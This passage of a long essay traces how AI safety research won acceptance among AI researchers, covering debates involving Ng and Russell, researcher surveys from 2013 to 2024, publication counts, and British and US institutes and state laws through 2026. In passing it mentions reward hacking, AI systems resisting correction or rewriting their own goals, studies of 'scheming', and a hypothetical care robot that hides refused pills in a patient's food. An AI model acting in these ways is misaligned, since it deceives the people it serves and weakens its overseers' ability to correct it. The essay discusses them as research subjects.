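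Ng's argument is about the value of early research, and it could be right even if the danger is real. People who work on a machine nobody knows how to build will probably make wrong assumptions about it. The record up to then supports Ng to some extent. Yudkowsky considered most of his own work from before 2002 obsolete, and the Andersons' logical rules were of little use for neural networks. The same researchers could also have spent their time reducing errors in medical software or making cars safer.

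Russell replied that the situation was more like spending billions to move humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe. Companies were already spending heavily to make AI as general as possible, so he thought they should plan for success. His reply weakens Ng's comparison but doesn't fully answer Ng's practical point. People on Mars would obviously need air, but in 2015 researchers could only guess which features of a future machine would make it hard to control. The problems of reward hacking and oversight are a better answer to Ng because they occur in existing machines.

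In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, surveyed 193 AAAI fellows, a title the association gives to distinguished researchers. AAAI sent the anonymous survey on his behalf. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the fellows thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

| Answer | Share of the 80 replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
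| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni reported the result that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under the headline that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable future, so 92.5% of the replies supported him. The sample was small but distinguished, and none of its members had an obvious interest in playing down the field's prospects. It was good evidence that the most successful AI researchers did not consider superintelligence urgent in 2016.

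Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine in November. They pointed out that Etzioni's survey asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, so a fellow who expected it in 30 years could be very worried without the survey recording it. They cited an earlier survey in which more than half of respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or very badly for humanity. They compared Etzioni's complaint that pessimists ignore the benefits of AI to accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity.

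Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell were right that Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll of AAAI fellows asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was dangerous. The poll therefore could not support the headline of Etzioni's article, which said that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat. But three-quarters of the fellows who replied thought superintelligence was possible, and most of these thought it was more than 25 years away. This result is more consistent with Russell's case for early research than with a claim of urgency.

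Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Horvitz took an intermediate position in a 2015 article for *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main US computing society. They doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen because the theory of computation limits how efficiently any program can learn and reason, but allowed that self-improvement might produce significant jumps in ability. They wanted computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control even if they judged the risk very small and far in the future.

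They gave priority, however, to dangers already present or close: programming errors, cyberattacks, machines that take instructions too literally, unclear handovers between people and machines, and effects on jobs and inequality. Wiener had described the problem of overly literal machines in 1960, and they named it after the sorcerer's apprentice. Horvitz, who had chaired the 2009 panel that wanted to reassure the public, was now telling computer scientists in general that dealing with such failures was part of their work.

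### Why opinion changed

The order of events and the participants' own statements suggest that progress in machine learning made researchers willing to listen to safety concerns, and that Russell and other insiders then made it respectable to agree with those concerns in public. Funding and testable problems came slightly later and turned agreement into research. Some of the six usual explanations have more evidence than others.

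Progress in AI is the explanation best supported by people who were there. Selman wrote that AI researchers had developed planning and reasoning on the assumption that somebody would supply the machine with perceptions. Even the robot car that Thrun's team built in 2005 in effect drove blind. Once neural networks could recognise objects and speech, systems could use decades of other research, and companies began to invest in the field on an unprecedented scale. He added that researchers had not predicted this advance and that many had given up on neural networks. The abstract of *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer*, an interview with Russell in *Science*, also links the new concern to breakthroughs in machine learning. The 2009 panel had been reassured by slow progress, so faster progress was bound to weaken its argument.

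But progress doesn't explain why some researchers became concerned and others didn't. Ng and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led Facebook's AI research, knew the new methods as well as anyone and remained unconvinced. Russell had included a section called "What if we do succeed?" in the first edition of his textbook in 1994, when computer vision was still poor. Faster progress seems to have made the question timely, but people still answered it according to what they already believed about goals and control.

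Endorsement by insiders is an explanation that fits the dates closely. According to Slate Star Codex, people who dismissed the danger in about 2007 said that only cranks on the internet believed in it, and after Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates had spoken, they said that no real expert did. The blog responded with a list of experts, including McAllester and Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. It also quotes Russell as saying that senior colleagues who had never expressed concern in public were privately taking the issue very seriously. Russell was campaigning for the cause, and the colleagues he described are anonymous, but if his report is accurate, part of the apparent change in 2015 was a change in what researchers were willing to say. A joint letter would have helped, because it is easier to sign as one of thousands than to speak alone.

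Money cannot explain the letter, because Musk announced his donation after leading researchers had signed it, and he cited their signatures as his reason. The institute's earlier backers had also failed to win it acceptance. By 2015 MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were each spending about $1 million a year, yet GiveWell still described mainstream attention before the letter as limited. After January 2015 money mattered a great deal. Three hundred groups prepared proposals within a few weeks, which curiosity alone would not explain, and Berkeley's centre depended on a large grant. Many applicants may have relabelled existing research, but they still had to explain to reviewers how it made AI safer.

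The availability of tractable problems also explains only part of the support for safety research. "Concrete Problems" appeared seventeen months after the letter, too late to have persuaded the signatories. Its five problems probably did more to recruit younger machine-learning researchers after 2016 than to persuade established ones. The research priorities document, which accompanied the letter, did offer specialists in verification and security problems they could work on immediately. Selman observed that researchers still had no consensus on how to respond to human-level AI, but he thought technical safeguards were a promising direction, partly because they contained "many interesting research opportunities".

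New names explain the least about why safety research gained support. The term "AI safety" was available from 2011 but had no visible effect, and supporters were still writing "Friendly AI" in the month of the letter. A less odd name may have made it easier to publish a paper or apply for a grant, but no participant quoted here gives it as a reason for changing their mind.

The engineering form of the public-safety argument is harder to assess. It removed a common objection from sceptics. Slate Star Codex found them repeating two points, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that demands to ban AI research were foolish, and replied that the leaders of the safety movement agreed with both. Selman thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but could hardly restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, and he considered an agreement to build in safeguards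 more promising. But Weld and Etzioni had made an engineering argument in 1994, as had Yampolskiy in 2011, and neither argument won over the profession. The argument seems to have needed AI systems that worked and an advocate of Russell's standing.

More than 8,000 people signed in support of a research agenda that did not rule out regulation. In it, Russell and colleagues included law and policy, asked which policies governments might adopt, and mentioned a lawyer's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission. The Future of Life Institute, in its call for proposals, invited policy centres to compare voluntary guidelines with mandatory rules. But people can support research on regulation without supporting regulation itself, so the signatures are weak evidence of how AI researchers would have received an actual law.

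## What surveys and publication records show about acceptance since 2013

Surveys can reach researchers who would refuse to sign an open letter, although most people who receive a questionnaire ignore it. Since 2013, several surveys of AI researchers have covered the dangers of advanced AI more directly than Etzioni's 2016 poll did, and some have included questions about whether safety research deserves more support.

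### From conference enthusiasts to ordinary authors

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts. They wanted to know how common it was to worry that superintelligence would arrive within a few decades, and how common it was to ignore the idea or consider it science fiction. About 170 of the roughly 550 people they approached replied. The respondents expected superintelligence to follow within 30 years of the first machines with human-level ability (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

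The survey's results depended heavily on who responded. Slate Star Codex reports that the whole sample put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18%, while a subgroup drawn from a list of 100 leading AI researchers put it at 8%. Other respondents came from conferences on the philosophy of AI and on AGI, so they had already chosen to spend time on such questions. The survey showed that some experts were worried, but it was a poor guide to how many AI researchers in general were.

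In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed a more ordinary sample, inviting 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 (22%) replied. One question summarised Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI might pursue goals contrary to people's. According to Slate Star Codex, whose author was the partner of the survey's lead author, 70% of respondents considered this at least a moderately important problem, and 5% put it among the most important in the field. But 63% agreed with Ng about the timing, judging work on the problem now to be less valuable than work on the field's other problems, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable.

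The 2016 answers also changed with the wording. About 29% of respondents thought it likely that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. When another question described such an event, in which machines go from human level to far beyond it within two years, the median respondent gave it a 10% chance. Some respondents may have found the argument sound but the event improbable, and others may not have known what "intelligence explosion" meant.

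### How many want more safety research

AI Impacts also asked in 2016 how much society should prioritise AI safety research. According to Slate Star Codex, 35% of respondents answered "more" and 12% "much more", a total of 47%. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues put a similar question to authors from the same two conferences, and 68% wanted higher priority (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and in autumn 2023. The 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), covered six publication venues instead of two and followed the release of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters on AI safety.

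| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Wanted more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 22% | 47% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 17% | 68% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |

The first two surveys defined safety research differently, which may explain some of the large rise between them. The 2016 survey defined it as research aimed primarily at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities, and its examples included long-term existential risk. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues described it as work that makes systems harder to break, easier to trust and more likely to do what their operators want, and their examples did not mention existential risk. Researchers could want more of that work without worrying about superintelligence.

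Zhang and colleagues, who give the 2016 figure as 49%, acknowledged that the new definition might explain part of the difference. In its later surveys, AI Impacts kept close to its original definition and still found about 70% in favour. Support seems to have grown substantially between 2016 and 2022, whatever the effect of the 2019 wording.

What these respondents supported is less clear. Even the original definition covered existential risk, interpretability (making a system's workings understandable to people), formal verification and policy research, so people with quite different concerns could choose the same answer. In the 2016 survey, for example, nearly half the respondents wanted more safety research in general, but fewer than one in ten thought Russell's particular problem deserved attention ahead of others. Respondents were also judging safety research against its current level.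 Spending on it grew between 2019 and 2023, so a steady 70% wanting more implies that the amount they would accept had grown too.

Zhang and colleagues looked up 446 people who did not reply and compared them with the respondents. The respondents had a lower mean h-index, a measure of output and citations (about 14 against 20), and more of them worked in universities (80% against 68%). The survey may therefore represent doctoral students better than senior researchers or people in companies.

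### A 10% chance and a 3% worry

Two large surveys from 2024 seem to contradict each other. AI Impacts collected answers to its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 authors, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 answers after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

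The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher. Respondents also moved up the date by which they saw a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, from 2047 to 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap, which suggests that respondents' estimates about the distant future, including those about extinction, are unreliable.

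The other survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), came from University College London. The team wrote to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked people to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, then sorted 3,718 answers into categories.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
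|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues presented the last figure as a corrective to AI safety's emphasis on long-term dangers. They also criticised AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters with special access to the future. In their view, asking for the probability of a single, predefined kind of disaster conceals how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. They pointed out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. A respondent who had never considered extinction still has to enter a number, and 5% or 10% may simply be a polite way of saying "unlikely".

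O'Donovan and colleagues' own question has the opposite weakness, since it lets respondents name only one concern. A researcher may think there is a 10% chance of extinction this century and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Someone afraid of losing control of advanced AI might also have been counted under "alignment and control", a separate category. Together the two categories total at most 7%, so extreme dangers are the main concern of only a minority even if both are counted. The two surveys are compatible if many researchers think such dangers are possible but few rank them first, which is also what AI Impacts found in 2016.

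Both samples are less reliable than their size suggests. The London survey's stated response rate of 7.6% matches the number of people who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 responses it analysed amount to only about 4% of the people invited. The AI Impacts survey probably had too few respondents from the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws respondents. Its results were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

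"Catastrophe", like "safety", can mean many things. A study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists in AI risk to assess 24 kinds of danger. GlobeNewswire's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that they judged 18 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if current trends continued, and five more than 10% likely even with reasonable precautions. The study counted more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also financial losses above $100 billion, which one bad cyberattack might cause without killing anybody. Its 10% therefore refers to much milder events than the 10% in AI Impacts' survey, and its respondents were people who assess AI risks for a living. Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, said that risks of this size would be intolerable in nuclear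 power or aviation. Here the comparison supports demands on governments as well as on engineers.

### Familiarity, persuasion and trust

Few studies have tested which way of presenting the subject persuades researchers. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns gave 28 machine-learning researchers a set of introductory readings on AI safety and asked how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. The researchers preferred texts that machine-learning researchers had written for their colleagues, which were mostly more technical and less philosophical than the others. This fits the history of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the difficulties of Yudkowsky's early manuals. But the sample was very small, and the study compared whole texts, so it can't show whether readers responded to the argument, the style or the author's profession.

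Many researchers also hold opinions on safety without knowing its main arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a paper published in 2025, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the usual name for the argument Omohundro made in 2008. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may have made some people worry, but worried people are also more likely to read about them. In 2019, 15% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents called themselves very familiar with AI safety, and only 3% said they were not familiar with it at all. The definition was broader then, so a researcher who worked on robustness could claim to be very familiar with AI safety without knowing the older debate.

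Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers to rate, from 0 to 3, how much they trusted various bodies to shape advanced AI in the public interest. Scientific associations such as AAAI scored above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74, while national governments and armed forces scored low. Of the respondents, 59% agreed that research institutions should discuss the ethical implications of potentially harmful work before publishing it, with the option of withholding parts of it.

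O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, who shared the public's wish for more regulation but were more optimistic about the technology. They also cite a poll of 475 AAAI members, 77% of whom preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. These findings suggest that researchers do not simply welcome safety as engineering and resist it as regulation. However, neither question had respondents choose between a professional standard and a law, and a general wish for regulation does little to show which rules a researcher would accept.

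### Counting papers

Publication counts avoid low response rates, but they depend just as much on how safety is defined. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 and found a significant increase in research after 2015. They included AI ethics, policy, privacy and fairness. Interpretability contributed most of the growth, while the topics closest to Friendly AI, such as reward hacking and building machines that people can safely interrupt, remained small areas of research. Juric and colleagues noted that much interesting work never reached a journal and that MIRI had decided to keep most of its research private for security reasons, so their counts leave out much of what the field's founders were doing.

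Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, read the literature more closely. They searched two databases in November 2023, added papers by following references from 11 influential works, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383. They also found steady growth, starting in 2016. Most of the papers dealt with practical faults in existing systems, and the largest group concerned noisy data and outliers (examples unlike the rest). Undesirable behaviour was the smallest of their eight categories of risk. It included studies of whether an AI would accept correction and what happens when it can modify its own code, both questions that Yudkowsky had raised in 2001.

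On this basis, they argued that treating AI safety as the prevention of existential risk may exclude researchers who approach it from other directions, mislead the public about what the field covers, and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who reject forecasts of such risk. They preferred to connect AI safety with the long tradition of safety work in aviation, medicine and computing. This is the engineering form of the public-safety argument, plus the claim that most of the field already works that way.

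Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method makes that claim look somewhat stronger than it is. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", which brought in a good deal of ordinary work on reliable classifiers. They also excluded blogs and forums, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, a limit they acknowledged. The review is good evidence that a large technical literature does not depend on predictions of extinction, but weaker evidence about what people who call themselves AI safety researchers mostly do.

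A larger count, in Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), found that about 6% of papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 concerned safety or ethics. The conferences included the leading ones in machine learning and language processing. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers from 102,329. Of those selected, 2,874 concerned only safety, 2,959 only ethics and 609 both. By comparison, a separate symposium held for machine ethics in 2005 gathered 19 papers.

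Safety nevertheless lacked one common sign of an established research area, a peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found none when they compared the ethics and safety literatures in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They took 1,770 ethics papers from two peer-reviewed ethics conferences founded in 2018, one on AI, ethics and society, which AAAI co-sponsors, and the other on fairness, accountability and transparency. For safety, they added 1,397 papers from the publications of 35 organisations and a number of individual researchers to the 383 from the earlier review, for a total of 1,780. The near-equal totals reflect how they collected the papers and don't show that the two fields are the same size.

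Their data go up to July 2025. The nearest thing to a dedicated safety conference since then is the annual meeting of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which has a substantial group of technical safety researchers but also covers ethics. The lack of a separate venue may mean that safety researchers never built the usual institutions of a discipline, or that they had less need to because the main conferences accepted their papers. If Russell's comparison with bridges is right, having less need for a separate venue would be a kind of success.

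### A community with its own institutions

Some scholars attribute the growth of AI safety to an epistemic community of researchers and supporters, meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. On this account, the values came from the study of existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future). Online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions then drew in students and taught them which problems mattered. Members brought the community's assumptions with them when they took jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations.

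This describes quite well how a subject could grow for two decades with little help from universities. It doesn't show that the assumptions are wrong, since a close-knit group may be right about a danger that others have overlooked. But the group's agreement deserves less weight if its members learned the same arguments on the same forum than if they reached them separately. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) cites the further criticism that these ties made the field ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders.

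Some members of the field agree. *Big Picture AI Safety* summarises interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, all of whom took existential risk from AI seriously. Their views on the community's mistakes varied, but the most common themes included relying too much on theoretical argument, being too insular and putting people off with strange or extreme views. Goertzel and Karnofsky had made similar complaints more than ten years earlier.

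Transformer, a publication on AI policy and safety, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a small circle of researchers, funders and AI company employees who often work in the same buildings and sometimes live together. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI. These connections make it easy to share results and find staff, but they also make it easier to mistake agreement among friends for evidence. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, ignore mainstream conferences and rediscover existing methods. Other critics compare studies of "scheming" by AI systems to research on ape language 50 years ago, when committed scientists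 read too much into what the animals did.

Safety researchers reply that the usual academic route is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Researchers across machine learning now post papers online before review, and some reviewers have chatbots do their reviewing. Universities also struggle to get access to leading models. In 2025 training one took more than 100,000 specialised processors and hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies keep the inner workings of their best models to themselves. Many researchers therefore feel they have to join a company to study the most important systems.

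The reply is partly convincing, especially about access, because a university laboratory can't examine a model that its owner won't share. But it doesn't explain everything. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Only the last reason has much to do with speed. Company review can also influence research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, which affected the projects people chose.

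Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for any mention of an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of the main claim, and found none. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations seriously. With only ten papers, judged by one person, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie argues that alignment needs stricter standards than the rest of AI because its researchers have to show that something terrible will not happen, and high average performance is no evidence of that. He points to commercial aviation, whose designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but only as an analogy, since nobody has the data to calculate such a number for AI. His argument implies that people need strong evidence before relying on research that finds a system safe,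 just as they do before relying on the system itself.

Universities have become more welcoming. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared the old suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion, but says safety research is now extremely popular among students. Applications to one training programme that pairs beginners with mentors rose about twentyfold in three years. Student demand matters for recognition because departments need people to teach those students, though much of the training still depends on the same few donors.

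### Present harms and future ones

The longest-running objection from other researchers is about priorities. In this dispute, AI ethics means the study of what AI systems do to people and societies, including bias, surveillance and unfair decisions, whereas machine ethics researchers wanted to put ethical principles into the machine. Many people in AI ethics argue that talk of extinction draws money, talent and public attention away from harms that are already happening, often to people with little power. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument and describe its result as "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with speculative dangers. In the care home, an ethics researcher might ask whether the robot understands patients with a foreign accent as well as it understands other patients, and object if the whole research budget went on preventing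 the robot from rewriting its own goals.

Roytburg and Miller contrast this with a complaint from the engineering side that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a system. The distraction argument depends on the factual claim that attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other. The similar numbers of safety and ethics papers at conferences don't settle whether this is true, because nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been with less attention to safety. The London survey suggests that most researchers still worry mainly about immediate harms, despite the publicity about extinction. But their worries don't determine what donors fund or what governments discuss.

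Safety and ethics researchers mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship and found that about 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. More than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics came from 5% of papers, so a few people changing jobs could separate the fields further. But 51% of authors with at least two papers in the collection had used terms from both subjects, which suggests the division is less complete than the collaboration figures imply.

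Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the groups deal with each other. In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, people avoid the disagreement and get on with technical work. In compartmentalised coexistence, the groups share conferences but divide the topics, with fairness for one and alignment for the other. In critical bridging, they state their disagreements openly and work together on problems that both recognise. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend this last approach and suggest transparency, reproducibility and weak governance as suitable problems. For example, a patient may want to know why the care robot called a nurse, while an engineer may suspect that the robot has learned the wrong goal. Both need a way to find out how it reached its decision.

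The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is the main attempt to build an institution for such work. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting most of them through the association's 2026 conference. Participants from technical, social, legal and philosophical backgrounds agreed that AI safety needs more studies of how real people respond to AI systems. The technical researchers valued such studies less than the others did and collaborated less often across disciplines. The conference was meant to bring the two sides together, so reluctance is probably greater among researchers who stay away.

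## Public safety in law and government policy, 2023–2026

When Hibbard drafted his regulation in 2003, no government had an office that could have enforced it, and McGinnis's 2010 call for public grants led to no known programme. By December 2026, Britain and the United States each had a public body that tested advanced AI models. Three American states had enacted safety laws for the most capable models, and members of Congress had written three bills that would let officials block a dangerous model.

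### From one sentence to two institutes

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Russell, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Russell had earlier drawn comparisons with bridges and fusion reactors, which are engineers' responsibility, whereas people expect governments to deal with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no measure, so a signatory might have wanted a treaty, a licensing agency or only more research.

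In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Britain turned an existing taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own. Both institutes were to test models and study their risks, but they could not stop a company from releasing a product and relied on companies to give them access voluntarily.

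There was little agreement on what the new institutes should protect people from. In a speech in London on the day the summit opened, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, asked whether it was not existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with faked explicit photographs. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads her remark as a challenge to the organisers' emphasis on extreme risks, and calls safety a "boundary object", an idea that lets different groups cooperate without agreeing on a definition. President Biden issued an executive order on AI the same week that used "safety" for matters as different as civil rights, jobs and biological weapons. This broad usage made it easy to find supporters for AI safety, but it also meant that a later government could keep the parts it liked and stop using the word.

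### What the new names kept and dropped

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also created a team at the institute to study criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That left out most of what AI ethics researchers mean by harm. The institute continued to work on the older worry about losing control of machines, and launched a £15 million fund for alignment research that July.

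The original US AI Safety Institute was meant to advance "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI" (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini, *What Is AI Safety?*, 2025). In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test models for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

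According to Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, the centre's new purpose was to be industry's main contact in government for testing and research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI. The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five priorities for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Secure deployment comes closest to protecting the public, while the other four concern the industry or the country's rivals.

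The centre's third name followed an executive order of September 2026, in which President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's role in the same words as before, with "SI" in place of "AI". In this official usage, the term covers everything agencies used to call AI, including mail-sorting software, rather than only an intellect far beyond the best human minds. Drawing on internal documents and recordings, Dinner (2026) reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* that NASA's leaders were hurrying to make the change and that some employees were uneasy about it.

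The centre remained small, receiving $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It went through two directors in 2026, one of whom lasted only days, and in November the head of NIST was its acting director. Former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared this would let politicians alter the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money and attention. The centre's access to models had meanwhile improved through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test systems before and after release, as reported in CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

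### The bill that failed in California

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first major American attempt to regulate the most capable models. Like Hibbard's draft, the bill used a computing threshold, but one based on the total operations used to train a model rather than a machine's speed. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost over $100 million to train. A computer running at Hibbard's threshold of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would take more than 3,000 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

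SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Wang contrasts the bill with the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding document that treated discrimination as a safety problem and called for independent audits of ordinary systems. If the care robot hid refused pills in one patient's food, it would fail the Blueprint's test of a safe and effective system, but SB 1047 would not have applied.

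Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill, calling it the bare minimum for effective regulation. They complained that sandwich shops and hairdressers faced more rules than AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. AI systems were harder to inspect than kitchens, however, because nobody had an agreed test for whether a model posed an unreasonable risk.

The bill's academic opponents gave different reasons. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image collection helped start the deep-learning boom, supported governing AI but argued that this bill would make developers liable for what others did with their models. She also thought the shutdown requirement would discourage companies from releasing the freely downloadable and modifiable models that university researchers depend on. Ng wanted government to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying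 technology. LeCun also rejected the bill's aim, because he considered existential risk an illusion spread by a few think tanks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public, but objected that the bill covered only large and expensive models. He argued that a small model used in a hospital or a power grid might be more dangerous, so the bill could give people a false sense of security. He then asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a group on what the state should do instead. In June 2025 the group recommended more disclosure by companies, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and California's next law adopted much of this advice. Li's part in this work suggests that she had objected to the means SB 1047 used rather than to its aim.

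### What the enacted laws require

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after his veto. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. All three laws rely on disclosure, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new duties, gives the dates and main differences.

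| Bill | Status | Main mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | The governor vetoed it in 2024 | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audits, incident reports, ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Published safety plan, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety plan, incident reports, registration of developers |
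| SB 315, Illinois | Audits begin in 2028 | Published safety plan, incident reports, yearly independent audits |

These mechanisms protect the public at different points. Officials learn from registration which companies they have to watch. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published plan, and auditors check whether the company follows the plan, including the parts that outsiders can't see. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong and may prevent it from happening again. Under SB 53, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

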